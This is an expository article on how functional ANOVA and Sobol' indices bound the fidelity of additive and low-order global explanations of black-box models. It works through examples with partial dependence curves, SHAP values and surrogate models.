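# How much of a black-box model a low-order summary can capture: functional ANOVA, interaction strength and the fidelity of global explanations

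## Global summaries of a model and how their fidelity is scored

A global explanation of a machine-learning model is a simplified account of how the model's output depends on its input variables, meant to hold across all the data the model is likely to receive. Most global explanations in use describe the separate effect of each variable, and some add the effects of pairs. Neural networks and large ensembles of decision trees can have more complex interactions, which these explanations leave out. Functional ANOVA (analysis of variance applied to a function) measures the size of the omitted part by dividing the variance of the model's output among single variables, pairs, triples and larger groups.

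### The model, the summary and the inputs that count

A black-box model is one that an investigator studies only by feeding in inputs and observing the outputs. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) uses the term in the same sense. For example, a lender might score loan applications with a small neural network that takes the applicant's income, existing debt and age and returns a score between 0 and 100. The network is a black box to an analyst who can only enter applications and read off the scores. We write the model as f and its d inputs as x1 to xd, so here d = 3. The term describes how people study the model, whether or not its code is secret. An engineer who has all the weights may still treat the network as a black box because the weights are so hard to interpret.

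A summary g is a simpler function meant to describe f over all its inputs. For example, g might start at 50, add 20 for a high income and subtract 20 for a low one. "Income matters most" is not a summary in this sense, because nobody can compute a score from it.

Comparing g with f over all inputs requires deciding how much weight each input gets. The reference distribution sets these weights. It is the probability distribution of inputs used to compute averages and variances. For the lender, the natural choice is the mix of applications it actually receives. Whether a summary is good can depend on this choice. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, give the example of a system that recognises animals, where an explanation that ignores marsupials may be reasonable in North America but is not in Australia.

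Local explanations account for only one prediction. *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what experts need from explanations of credit decisions, includes a global and a local chart. The global chart shows the average contribution of each input to the outcome. The local chart starts from the average "good credit" score of 0.7 and adds the contributions of one applicant's inputs one by one until the score reaches 0.32 and the system declines the credit.

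A good local explanation can be a poor global one. In an example from *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026), a model rejects an applicant whose debt is low but whose income falls below a threshold. Income explains that decision well, since the model would probably reject anyone else with the same income, whatever their age. But income alone may explain little across all applicants if the outcome depends on how the inputs combine. Poyiadzi and colleagues note that a simple function can match a complicated model closely on a small region, but the match usually worsens as the region grows. Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki (2025) add in *EXPLAINREDUCE* that if a model approximates a complex function, a global explanation may have to describe that function itself, which would explain nothing.

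### The common formats

The partial dependence plot is probably the most familiar global explanation. To draw one for income, the analyst sets every applicant's income to the same value, leaves debt and age unchanged, averages the network's scores, and repeats this for a range of incomes. Each input has its own curve, which shows the average output of f at each value of that input while the other inputs vary as they do in the data.

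Feature-importance bars compress each input to a single number, whose meaning depends on the method. Permutation importance is the rise in the model's error after the analyst shuffles one input's values among the cases. SHAP importance splits every prediction into one contribution per input and averages the size of each input's contributions. Molnar, König and colleagues (2020), in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, trained a boosted-tree model on twenty inputs of pure noise to predict a target that was also noise. Permutation importance on fresh data was zero for every input, because none of them helped to predict the target. SHAP importance was well above zero for several inputs, because the overfitted model did use them. Both results were correct. Neither set of bars is a summary g, because a bar shows the size of an input's importance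 but not whether the input raises or lowers the prediction.

A linear surrogate is a linear function, with one coefficient per input, that an analyst fits to the model's outputs instead of the original data. Distilled additive models are more flexible because they allow a curve of any shape for each input. In *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018) trained such models to reproduce the outputs of neural networks, including one for credit data from the scoring company FICO. Domain experts expected the output to move steadily in a known direction for 16 of the inputs, and the curves agreed for 15. The exception was the number of months since the applicant's most recent account opened, for which the curve moved in the opposite direction. When Tan and colleagues varied this input across its range for every case, the network's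 output rose in 70% of cases, although the experts had expected it to fall. The curve therefore matched the direction of the network's response in most cases, but not in the other 30%.

An additive summary is a constant plus one function of each input. Linear surrogates, distilled additive models and sums of partial dependence curves all have this form.

### Computing fidelity by hand

Fidelity is the degree to which g reproduces the outputs of f. The usual score is R-squared:

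R² = 1 − E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / Var(f(x))

Here E is the average over the reference distribution, and Var(f(x)) is the variance of the model's output over the same distribution. A score of 1 means that g matches f wherever the reference distribution has any weight. A g that always returns the model's average output scores 0. *When stakes are high* (2020), which replaces a complex insurance-pricing model with simpler surrogates, describes R² as the percentage of the black box's variance that the surrogate captures.

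Suppose that age has no effect on the output of the lender's network and that income and debt are each either low or high. There are then four kinds of applicant, and suppose the reference distribution gives each a probability of one quarter.

| Income | Debt | Network f | Income-only summary | Squared error | Income-and-debt summary | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | 40 | 30 | 100 | 45 | 25 |
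| low | high | 20 | 30 | 100 | 15 | 25 |
| high | low | 90 | 70 | 400 | 85 | 25 |
| high | high | 50 | 70 | 400 | 55 | 25 |

The network's average score is 50. Its four scores differ from that average by −10, −30, 40 and 0, so the variance is (100 + 900 + 1600 + 0) / 4 = 650. The income-only summary is the rule from earlier, 50 plus or minus 20. Its mean squared error is 250, so its fidelity is 1 − 250/650, or about 0.62. The second summary also adds 15 for low debt and subtracts 15 for high debt. Its mean squared error is 25, so its fidelity is about 0.96.

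At a branch where every applicant has a low income, the same network gives scores of 40 and 20, with a variance of 100. The mean squared error of the same income-and-debt summary is still 25, so its fidelity drops to 0.75 although neither function has changed. Fidelity also depends on the inputs when the models are real. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a network on California house prices, using only the middle 80% of the income range, and compared it with a linear surrogate. The surrogate's fidelity was about 0.65 on that middle range and 0.29 on the lowest-income tenth.

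R² also falls when a summary has the right shape but the wrong scale, while correlation is unaffected. Halving every adjustment in the income-and-debt summary leaves its correlation with the network at 0.98 but lowers R² to 0.72. A high correlation between a model and its surrogate therefore does not guarantee high fidelity.

### Fidelity, accuracy and mechanism

Fidelity compares g with f, so none of this arithmetic used the applicants' repayment records. Those records are needed to measure accuracy, which compares either g or f with what actually happened. *φ-Table* (2025), which builds a linear summary of a fitted model, explicitly aims to describe the model's behaviour rather than the process that generated the data. An auditor wants a summary that reproduces the model's errors, so if the lender's network is badly wrong about young applicants, a faithful summary should be wrong about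 them in the same way.

Even a high fidelity score does not establish how well a surrogate predicts the actual outcomes. Eshbaugh trained a network to predict medical insurance costs and fitted a linear surrogate to it with a fidelity of 0.92. Scored against the actual costs, the network had an R² of 0.87 and the surrogate only 0.67, lower than the 0.78 of a linear model that Eshbaugh trained directly on the costs. If the surrogate's departures from the network had been unrelated to the network's own errors, the surrogate's R² would have been roughly 0.8, so the two kinds of error must have reinforced each other. This is one network on one dataset, but the definition of fidelity allows the same result elsewhere. The California network gives a second example. Its surrogate had about the same fidelity on the highest-income tenth as on the middle range, yet it predicted prices better than the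 network on the highest-income tenth and worse on the middle range.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the model give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the steps of the explanation also match the model's activations layer by layer. R² measures only behavioural faithfulness. For example, a lookup table of the four scores above has a fidelity of exactly 1 but contains no information about how the network computes them.

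### What one curve per input cannot express

The income-and-debt summary misses each of the network's scores by 5 points, and no adjustment of its two curves can remove the error. High debt lowers the network's score by 20 points for a low-income applicant, from 40 to 20, and by 40 points for a high-income applicant, from 90 to 50. An additive summary has only one debt curve, so it must subtract the same amount for high debt at every income. The summary in the table subtracts 30 points, which is 10 too many for the low-income applicant and 10 too few for the high-income applicant.

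An interaction causes this. It is a part of the output that depends on several inputs jointly and cannot be written as a sum of functions of fewer inputs. The number of inputs involved is the order of the effect. The separate effects of income and debt have order one, and their interaction has order two. Tan and colleagues found an interaction in a network that predicts bicycle rentals. On working days demand peaks at 7–9 in the morning and 5–7 in the evening, and at weekends it peaks around midday. A single curve for time of day blends the two patterns and describes neither kind of day. Temperature also changes the pattern, which makes an interaction of order three.

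The interaction is a small correction in the lender's network, but in other models interactions can account for most of the variance. Molnar and colleagues simulated data from a formula with three independent inputs, each uniform between −1 and 1. The output is 3 times x1, plus a term in x2 whose slope is −6 when x3 is negative and +6 otherwise. They trained a random forest on the data and drew its partial dependence curve for x2. The curve was almost flat because the rising and falling halves cancel in the average, so a reader would conclude that x2 hardly matters. The loss of fidelity can be calculated from the formula. The x1 term has a variance of 3 and the x2 term a variance of 12. The true average curves for x2 and x3 are both flat, so the sum of all three curves captures 3 of the total variance of 15, a fidelity of 0.2.

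### Whose fault is a low score?

We can attribute the 0.2 to the interaction because we know the formula, but an analyst with a black box has only the score. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) turned several kinds of explanation into additive summaries and scored them against models from four families on 13 real datasets. Sums of partial dependence curves had an average R² of 0.70. Curves built from SHAP contributions reached 0.80, and curves built from LIME, which fits a small linear model around each case, reached 0.54. When each curve was rescaled by a fitted constant, partial dependence rose to about 0.81 and LIME to 0.76, so a good part of the original shortfall came from the choice of curves.

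Tan and colleagues' results on a loan-scoring network suggest that a better choice of summary could capture much of the remainder. Measured against the network's outputs, the partial dependence summary had a typical error of 3.85 and the distilled additive model 1.71, though both consist of one curve per input. Trying one summary after another shows only that a certain fidelity is possible, not that a higher one is impossible, so an analyst who stops at 0.81 cannot tell whether to look for better curves or to give up on single curves altogether. To decide, the analyst needs to know the highest fidelity that any summary of a given order could reach. This ceiling depends on the model and the reference distribution, not on any particular plot, which raises the question of whether it can be known before choosing a summary.

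## Splitting a model's output into main effects and interactions

Before drawing any curves, an analyst can examine the model f itself to look for the upper limit on a summary's fidelity. Functional ANOVA writes f as a sum of components: a constant, a main effect for each input, an interaction for each pair, and so on up to a component that involves all d inputs. If the inputs are independent, the variances of the components add up to the variance of f.

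### From crop tables to functions

Owen (2012), in *Sampling to understand high dimensional functions*, traces analysis of variance to a 1923 study by Fisher and MacKenzie of how potato varieties respond to manure, and illustrates the method with invented yields for three manure levels and four varieties. The average yield is 123 kg. Yields at manure level M3 average 19.4 kg more than that, and yields for variety V3 average 17.6 kg less. Adding these two main effects to the average gives a prediction of 124.8 kg for V3 at M3, but the yield in the example is 111.9 kg. The difference of −12.9 kg is the interaction.

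The scores from the lender's network split in the same way. Income moves the score 20 points up or down from the average, debt moves it 15 points, and their interaction moves it 5. The squares of these amounts, 400, 225 and 25, add up to 650, the variance of the network's scores.

Statisticians first extended this arithmetic from tables to functions so they could study statistics computed from samples, where the inputs are the observations. Hoyt and Owen (2020), in *Efficient estimation of the ANOVA mean dimension*, credit the general form to Wassily Hoeffding. In *A Class of Statistics with Asymptotically Normal Distribution* (1948), Hoeffding studied U-statistics, which average a function over every group of m observations in a sample. One example is the average absolute difference between two observations. He derived the variance of these averages and proved that their distribution approaches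 a normal curve as the sample grows. Efron and Stein (1981), in *The Jackknife Estimate of Variance*, used a similar decomposition to study the jackknife, which estimates a statistic's variance by recalculating the statistic with one observation left out at a time. They proved that the estimate tends to be too high.

The mathematician Ilya Sobol' used the decomposition in 1969 for numerical integration. In *On sensitivity estimation for nonlinear mathematical models* (1990), he used it to estimate how sensitive a model's output is to any chosen group of inputs, a problem much closer to explaining a black box.

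### Averaging and subtracting

Suppose that the inputs are independent, so that fixing some of them does not change the distribution of the others. The constant component is the mean of f, written E[f]. To find the main effect of x1, the analyst fixes x1, averages f over all the other inputs and subtracts the mean:

f1(x1) = E[f | x1] − E[f]

E[f | x1] is the average output at a given value of x1. With independent inputs, it is also the partial dependence curve for x1, so the main effect is that curve shifted so that its average is zero.

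For a pair, the analyst fixes both inputs, averages over the rest and subtracts everything of lower order:

f12(x1, x2) = E[f | x1, x2] − f1(x1) − f2(x2) − E[f]

The same step works for a group u of any size. If x_u stands for the inputs in the group, the component is

f_u(x) = E[f | x_u] − Σ f_v(x)

where the sum runs over every smaller group v inside u, including the empty group, whose component is the mean. This is the recursive formula. An analyst who applies it to all the groups, from the smallest to the largest, ends with components that add up to f exactly, because the last step subtracts all the others from f itself.

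Replacing each lower-order component by its own definition gives a formula that contains only averages of f. For a pair it is

f12(x1, x2) = E[f | x1, x2] − E[f | x1] − E[f | x2] + E[f]

The mean returns with a plus sign because each of the two subtracted averages already includes it, so the subtraction removes it once too often. For a general group the inclusion-exclusion formula is

f_u(x) = Σ (−1)^(|u| − |v|) E[f | x_v]

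where |u| is the number of inputs in u, and the sum now runs over every group v inside u, including u itself and the empty group. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, attribute this formula to Hoeffding, although Kuo, Sloan and colleagues (2010), in *On decompositions of multivariate functions*, presented an explicit formula for the components as new even for ANOVA.

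A function of d inputs has 2^d components, which is 8 for three inputs and more than a million for twenty, so nobody computes them all for a model with many inputs. Many useful quantities are sums of component variances, which an analyst can estimate without finding the components.

### Why the variances add up

Every component except the constant averages to zero over any one of its inputs, whatever the values of its other inputs. A main effect does so because its definition subtracts the mean. For a pair, averaging f12 over x2 at a fixed x1 turns the term E[f | x1, x2] into E[f | x1], which equals E[f] + f1(x1). The recursive formula subtracts both of these terms. It also subtracts f2(x2), which averages to zero, so the average of f12 is zero.

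Larger groups follow the same pattern. The averages in the inclusion-exclusion formula come in pairs with opposite signs that differ only in whether they fix x2. Averaging over x2 makes the two terms in each pair equal, so they cancel.

It follows that any two different components are uncorrelated. At least one input belongs to only one of them. For f1 and f12, this input is x2. If we average the product f1 × f12 over x2 while holding x1 fixed, f1 does not change and f12 averages to zero, so the product also averages to zero. This step requires independent inputs, so that x2 has the same distribution at every value of x1. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* that when inputs are correlated, the components can be correlated too, and their variances no longer sum to the variance of the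 model's output.

The variance of f is the average of (f − E[f])², and f − E[f] is the sum of all the components except the constant. Squaring the sum produces the square of each component plus the products of different components. The products average to zero, which leaves

Var(f) = Σ Var(f_u)

where the sum runs over every non-empty group u. The result holds for any f with a finite variance, however irregular its shape.

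Sobol' (2001), in *Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates*, defines the components by their zero averages and then obtains each one by integrating f over the inputs outside its group. The decomposition is therefore unique for a given reference distribution with independent inputs, meaning that no other set of components adds up to f and has these zero averages.

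### A worked example with three inputs

Let x1, x2 and x3 be independent, each equal to +1 or −1 with equal chance, and let

f = 2x1 + x2 + x1x2 + 2x1x2x3

An analyst who cannot see this formula can still query all eight inputs.

| x1 | x2 | x3 | Output f |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | 6 |
| +1 | +1 | −1 | 2 |
| +1 | −1 | +1 | −2 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| −1 | +1 | +1 | −4 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
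| −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −4 |

The eight outputs average 0, so the constant is 0. The four outputs with x1 = +1 average 2 and the four with x1 = −1 average −2, so the main effect of x1 is 2x1. The corresponding averages for x2 are 1 and −1, so its main effect is x2. Both averages for x3 are 0, so it has no main effect.

When x1 and x2 are both +1, the two outputs average 4. Subtracting the main effects of 2 and 1 leaves an interaction of 1. The same calculation gives −1 when x1 and x2 differ and 1 when both are −1, so the interaction is x1x2. The pairs that include x3 have no interaction.

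The remaining component involves all three inputs. At the point where each input is +1, the inclusion-exclusion formula gives 6 − 4 − 2 − 1 + 2 + 1 + 0 − 0 = 2. The 6 is the output, the 4, 2 and 1 that follow are the averages with two inputs fixed, the next 2, 1 and 0 are the averages with one input fixed, and the final 0 is the mean. The component equals 2x1x2x3 at all eight points.

| Component | Order | Variance | Share of variance |
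|---|---|---|---|
| 2x1 | 1 | 4 | 40% |
| x2 | 1 | 1 | 10% |
| x1x2 | 2 | 1 | 10% |
| 2x1x2x3 | 3 | 4 | 40% |

The variances add up to 10. The squares of the eight outputs add up to 80, so their average is also 10, as the identity requires. The main-effect share is the fraction of the variance due to main effects, here 5/10 or 50%. Adding the pairwise interaction raises the combined share for orders one and two to 60%.

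A main effect is an average over cases that may behave quite differently. Raising x1 from −1 to +1 changes the output by 10, 2, −2 or 6, depending on x2 and x3. The average change is 4, which is the change in the main effect 2x1. Fumagalli and colleagues describe a version of the decomposition that fixes the other inputs at a baseline instead of averaging over them. The effect of raising x1 would then be 10 with x2 and x3 both at +1, and 6 with both at −1. Partial dependence curves and the variance identity both use averages.

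### Sobol' indices and mean dimension

The first-order Sobol' index of an input is the variance of its main effect divided by the variance of f. The total Sobol' index also includes the variance of every interaction that contains the input. In the example, x1 has a first-order index of 0.4 and a total index of (4 + 1 + 4)/10 = 0.9.

| Input | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
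| x2 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| x3 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Sum | 0.5 | 1.9 |

The first-order indices add up to the main-effect share. The total indices add up to more than 1 because they count an interaction once for each of its inputs. An input's total index minus its first-order index is the share of variance from interactions that involve it. For x3 this difference is 0.4, although its partial dependence curve is flat. An analyst who dropped x3 after looking at the curve would discard an input that changes the output by 4 in every case. A total index of zero would have justified dropping x3, because no component with any variance would then contain it.

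Sobol' calculates an input's total index without listing its interactions, by subtracting from 1 the share of variance due to all components that exclude the input. In the example, the only component that excludes x1 is the main effect of x2, which has a share of 0.1, so the total index of x1 is again 0.9.

SHAP splits a single prediction among the inputs. Ferrere and colleagues note that when the inputs are independent, it divides each component equally among the inputs involved. At the point where each input is +1, the output is 6. The input x1 receives 2 from its main effect, half of the pairwise interaction and a third of the three-way interaction, about 3.17 in all. The input x2 receives about 2.17 and x3 about 0.67. A SHAP bar for x3 would be well above zero, but a reader could not tell from the bar that all of it came from an interaction.

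Mean dimension is the average order of the components, weighted by their shares of the variance. In the example it is 1 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.1 + 3 × 0.4 = 1.9, which is also the sum of the total indices. The two are equal for any f with independent inputs (Liu and Owen, 2006, *Estimating Mean Dimensionality of Analysis of Variance Decompositions*), because a component of order k contains k inputs and so counts toward k of the total indices. An analyst can therefore compute the mean dimension from the d total indices instead of 2^d − 1 variances.

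A mean dimension of 1 means that f is additive, and the maximum is d. Values in between do not determine the main-effect share. With three inputs, for example, a mean dimension of 1.9 is compatible with any main-effect share from 10%, with the other 90% of the variance in pairwise interactions, to 55%, with the other 45% in the three-way interaction. The mean dimension is more informative when it is close to 1, because the main-effect share is always at least 2 minus the mean dimension. A value of 1.1 therefore guarantees a share of at least 90%.

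A function with many inputs can still have a low mean dimension. Owen mentions a well-known integral from finance with 360 inputs whose integrand is nearly additive.

Main effects can dominate even when a formula multiplies its inputs together. Sobol' computes the indices for a product of eight factors, each of which depends on one input and averages 1. Two of the factors vary between 0 and 2, and the other six vary only between 0.75 and 1.25. The first-order indices are 0.329 for each of the two important inputs and 0.021 for each of the others, so main effects account for about 78% of the variance. The interaction between the two important inputs accounts for another 11%. Hoyt and Owen give a formula for the mean dimension of any such product, which here yields about 1.24. If every factor averaged 0 instead of 1, the mean dimension would be 8 and all the variance would come from the interaction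 among all eight inputs. This is because a factor that stays near 1 leaves the product of the others almost unchanged, while a factor centred on zero reverses the sign of that product about half the time.

### Inputs with two values and the Fourier expansion

The components in the three-input example are the four terms of its formula, as happens whenever the inputs are independent and each equals +1 or −1 with equal chance. O'Donnell (2014), in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, a textbook on functions of two-valued inputs, shows that every function of such inputs is a sum of products of distinct inputs, with at most one term for each group of inputs and a unique coefficient for each product. No squares are necessary because the square of +1 or −1 is 1. This sum is the Fourier expansion of f. The products are also called parity functions because a product's sign depends only on whether an even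 or odd number of its inputs equal −1.

The terms are the ANOVA components because of how averaging affects them. Averaging over x3 removes every term that contains x3, because its values at +1 and −1 cancel, and leaves the other terms unchanged. The average of f with a group u fixed therefore consists of the terms whose inputs all lie in u. Subtracting the components of the smaller groups leaves only the product of all the inputs in u, multiplied by its coefficient. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2025), in *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition*, state the same equality and use it as the starting point for an extension to correlated inputs.

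Each coefficient is the average of f multiplied by the corresponding product. For x1x2 in the example, the analyst multiplies each of the eight outputs by x1x2 and averages the results: (6 + 2 + 2 − 2 + 4 + 0 + 0 − 4)/8 = 1. Because the square of the product is always 1, the variance of a component is the square of its coefficient. The coefficients 2, 1, 1 and 2 give the variances 4, 1, 1 and 4.

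The expansion makes the shares easy to calculate for simple rules. The majority of three votes, which is +1 if at least two inputs are +1 and −1 otherwise, has the expansion (x1 + x2 + x3 − x1x2x3)/2. Each of the four squared coefficients is 1/4, so the main-effect share is 75% and the mean dimension is 1.5. The product x1x2x3 has a main-effect share of zero, and each of its partial dependence curves is flat.

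Computer scientists call Hoeffding's decomposition the Efron–Stein decomposition when the inputs are independent and can each take any number of values. *Satisfiability of Ordering CSPs Above Average* (2015) uses this name and presents the decomposition as a generalisation of the Fourier expansion.

If the two values are not equally likely, the products need an adjustment. In *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis*, Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022) study inputs that are +1 if a particular example was in a model's training set, which happens with probability p, and −1 otherwise. They subtract the mean, 2p − 1, from each input and divide by its standard deviation before forming the products. The adjusted products average to zero and are uncorrelated, so the squared coefficients again give the component variances.

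The adjustment can move variance from one order to another. Suppose the formula for f in the three-input example stays the same, but x3 now equals +1 with probability 0.9, while x1 and x2 remain evenly split. The mean of x3 is now 0.8, so the term 2x1x2x3 averages to 1.6x1x2 over x3, which adds to the pairwise interaction. The pairwise component becomes 2.6x1x2, with a variance of 6.76, and the variance of the three-way component falls from 4 to 1.44. The main effects still have a combined variance of 5, but the total variance rises to 13.2, so their share drops from 50% to about 38%. The share of orders one and two together rises from 60% to about 89%.

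## Why the main-effect share limits every additive summary

When the inputs are independent, the highest fidelity an additive summary can achieve is the model's main-effect share. The proof relies on the fact that every component except the constant averages to zero over any one of its inputs.

### The best additive summary

Let f0 be the mean of f and let r be the sum of all components of order two and above, so that

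f(x) = f0 + f1(x1) + … + fd(xd) + r(x)

Let g be any additive summary, with curves of any shape:

g(x) = c + g1(x1) + … + gd(xd)

Subtracting g from f leaves r plus another function, a, which collects the differences between the two constants and between the curves:

a(x) = (f0 − c) + (f1(x1) − g1(x1)) + … + (fd(xd) − gd(xd))

The mean squared error of g is then

E[(f − g)²] = E[(a + r)²] = E[a²] + 2E[a × r] + E[r²]

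The middle term is zero for the same reason that two different components are uncorrelated. Each piece of a depends on at most one input and each component of r on at least two, so every component of r contains an input that the piece lacks, and averages to zero over that input. The components of r are also uncorrelated with each other, so E[r²] is the sum of their variances. This leaves

E[(f − g)²] = E[a²] + Σ Var(f_u)

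where the sum runs over every group u of two or more inputs.

Because the sum does not depend on g and E[a²] cannot be negative, the error of any additive summary is at least the total variance of the interactions. It equals that total only when a is zero, so that g is the mean plus the main effects. Dividing this minimum error by Var(f) and subtracting the result from 1 gives the maximum R², which is the main-effect share. Hoyt and Owen (2023), in *Mean dimension of radial basis functions*, also give the mean plus the main effects as the closest additive function to f in mean square.

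For the lender's network, the interaction accounts for 25 of the total variance of 650, so no additive summary can explain more than 0.96 of the variance. The income-and-debt summary reaches that limit. The income-only summary also omits the main effect of debt, which has a variance of 225, so its error is 225 + 25 = 250. Adding a curve for debt could remove the 225, but the 25 from the interaction would remain.

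The ceiling can be high even for a function that seems to combine all its inputs at once. Hoyt and Owen study radial basis functions, which depend on the inputs only through their distance from a fixed point. One example is the distance from the origin for 100 independent standard normal inputs. By the leading term of their bound, its mean dimension is at most about 1.0025, so an additive summary can capture at least 99.7% of the variance. The squared distance is a sum of one term per input, and with 100 terms it is usually close to its average. Over such a narrow range the square root is almost a straight line, so the distance is almost a sum too. But the mean dimension of the Gaussian radial basis function, which falls off exponentially with the squared distance, can take any value between 1 and d, the number of inputs, depending on how fast the function falls off.

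### Adding pairs, triples and larger groups

The proof extends to a summary of order K, which is a sum of functions that each depend on at most K inputs. For each of these functions, a component of order K + 1 or more depends on at least one input that the function does not, and averaging the product of the two over that input again gives zero. The minimum error is therefore the total variance of the components above order K. The best summary keeps every component up to order K, and its fidelity is their share of the variance. In the three-input example, f = 2x1 + x2 + x1x2 + 2x1x2x3 with balanced inputs, fidelity is at most 50% with one curve per input, 60% with pairs and 100% with the triple.

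Raising a summary's order does not always improve its fit. Hegland and Pestov, in *Additive models in high dimensions*, note that for some functions of n inputs, no summary of order up to n − 1 approximates the function better than a constant. The product of n inputs, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, is one example, because its only component is the interaction among all n inputs.

An additive summary reaches the limit only if its curves come from averages. An analyst might instead choose one baseline case, change one input at a time and record how the output changes. Rahman (2013), *Approximation Errors in Truncated Dimensional Decompositions*, shows that if the baseline is chosen at random, the expected error of this additive summary is at least four times the minimum. The factor is at least 2^(K+1) for a summary built the same way with terms of up to K inputs.

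In the three-input example, setting every input to +1 as the baseline gives the summary 5x1 + 4x2 + 2x3 − 5. This summary is exact at the baseline and at the three points that differ from it in one input, but it is wrong by 8 or 12 at the other four. Its mean squared error is 52, while the minimum for an additive summary is 5. Since the total variance is 10, its R² is −4.2, and predicting the mean everywhere would be more accurate. The mean squared error averages 36 over all eight possible baselines.

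### Linear models on two-valued inputs

Saunshi and colleagues prove the same result for linear models in their Theorem 2.2. Their inputs again record which examples were in a network's training set, and f measures how the trained network performs on a test case. A linear datamodel approximates f by a constant plus one coefficient for each training example included. The mean squared error of the best such model equals the sum of the squared Fourier coefficients of order two and above, computed with the products adjusted for the probability p that an example is included.

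When each input takes only two values, a linear summary is as flexible as any additive one, because a straight line can pass through any two points. The proof rewrites the linear model in terms of the adjusted products. These are uncorrelated, so the best fit keeps the coefficients of orders zero and one and drops the others.

The theorem also shows that each fitted coefficient equals the average change in f from adding its example to the training set, with the rest of the set drawn at random. This holds only without regularisation, which penalises large coefficients during fitting. A penalty on their squares shrinks all of them by the same factor, and a penalty on their absolute values also sets the small ones to zero. Either penalty keeps the fitted model below the limit set by the main-effect share.

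Saunshi and colleagues also bound this leftover error as a fraction of the average of f², which differs from the variance of f when the mean is not zero. Take f = 10 + x1x2 with balanced inputs. The leftover error is 1 and the average of f² is 101, so the fraction is about 1%. But the main-effect share is zero, because the best linear model is a constant. A small fraction may therefore mean only that f varies little relative to its mean.

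### Which explanations reach the limit

When the inputs are independent, each partial dependence curve is a main effect plus the mean of f, so the curves are enough to build the best additive summary. Simply adding the d curves would count the mean d times, so *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (Tan, Hooker and colleagues, 2018) subtracts each curve's average and adds the mean of f once. For the three-input example this gives 2x1 + x2, with a fidelity of 0.5.

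Distilled additive models also reach this summary, because they are trained to minimise the squared error between their summed curves and the black box's output. Tan and colleagues explain that when f contains an interaction, the fitted curves include the best additive approximation to it and leave a residual of pure interaction. With independent inputs, enough data and flexible enough curves, distillation and partial dependence should agree. On the loan-scoring network, however, distillation had less than half the typical error of partial dependence. Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap, so dependence among the loan inputs is probably the cause.

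A linear surrogate's fidelity is usually lower than the main-effect share because main effects can be curved. Suppose f = x1 + x2², where both inputs are independent and uniform between −1 and 1. The function is additive, so its main-effect share is 100%. But the best straight-line fit to x2² is flat, because x2² rises equally on both sides of zero. The best linear surrogate therefore captures only the x1 term, whose variance is 1/3 out of a total of 19/45, giving a fidelity of about 0.79. A low score for a linear surrogate can thus come from curvature, interactions or both.

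### What SHAP bars include

SHAP values are also subject to the limit. Together with the mean, they add up exactly to the model's output for every case, but only because they divide every interaction equally among its inputs as well as including the main effects.

These values do not form an additive summary. As Tan and colleagues point out, the SHAP value of one input changes when the other inputs change, so no single curve can represent it. An analyst can get a curve by averaging the SHAP values of all cases with the same value of that input. If the inputs are independent, the interactions average to zero and only the main effect remains. The averaged SHAP curves therefore have the same fidelity as partial dependence.

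SHAP importance bars instead show the mean absolute SHAP value, so the interactions do not disappear. The three-input example shows the difference.

| Input | Main effect | SHAP value | Average size of main effect | SHAP bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 2x1 | 2x1 + x1x2/2 + 2x1x2x3/3 | 2 | 2.00 |
| x2 | x2 | x2 + x1x2/2 + 2x1x2x3/3 | 1 | 1.08 |
| x3 | 0 | 2x1x2x3/3 | 0 | 0.67 |

The bar for x3 is a third as long as the bar for x1, although x3 has a flat curve and contributes nothing to any additive summary. The bar for x1, however, is exactly as long as its main effect alone would make it, although x1 also takes part in interactions that account for half of the variance. These interactions increase the size of the SHAP value in some cases and reduce it in others, and here the changes cancel. To prevent this, Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2023), in *Unifying local and global model explanations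 by functional decomposition*, suggest averaging the size of each component before adding the shares. The bars would then be 3.17, 2.17 and 0.67.

Neither set of bars shows the limit. The additive function 2x1 + 1.08x2 + 0.67x3 has the same SHAP bars as the example, to two decimal places, but its main-effect share is 100%, compared with 50% for the example.

Enouen and Liu (2025), in *InstaSHAP*, prove a related result that allows correlated inputs: SHAP values can settle every hypothesis about a family of models if and only if no model in the family has interactions. They also prove that an extension of SHAP that assigns values to groups of up to k inputs cannot settle every hypothesis once interactions involve more than k inputs.

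Enouen and Liu advise training an additive model on the same data. If it easily matches the black box's accuracy or its predictions, they consider SHAP generally trustworthy on that dataset. However, only a match in predictions is evidence of a high main-effect share, because two models can be equally accurate and still disagree on many cases. A poor match is harder to interpret because, as they acknowledge, the additive model may have trained badly. In their test on classifying bird images, the additive model fell far behind the black box.

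### How input frequencies change the share

The limit applies to the average squared error of additive summaries, under one reference distribution and on one output scale. Summaries of other forms can do better. In the three-input example, the four-term formula is itself a short summary with a fidelity of 1.

The reference distribution can matter as much as the model. Let f = x1x2, where the inputs are independent, each equals +1 or −1, and each has mean m. A mean of 0 makes the two values equally likely, while a mean of 0.8 makes +1 appear 90% of the time. Write each input as its mean plus a deviation, x1 = m + z1 and x2 = m + z2. Then

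x1x2 = m² + m × z1 + m × z2 + z1z2

The second and third terms are the main effects and the last is the interaction. Each deviation has a variance of 1 − m², so each main effect has a variance of m²(1 − m²) and the interaction has a variance of (1 − m²)². Dividing the variance of the two main effects by the total gives

main-effect share = 2m² / (1 + m²)

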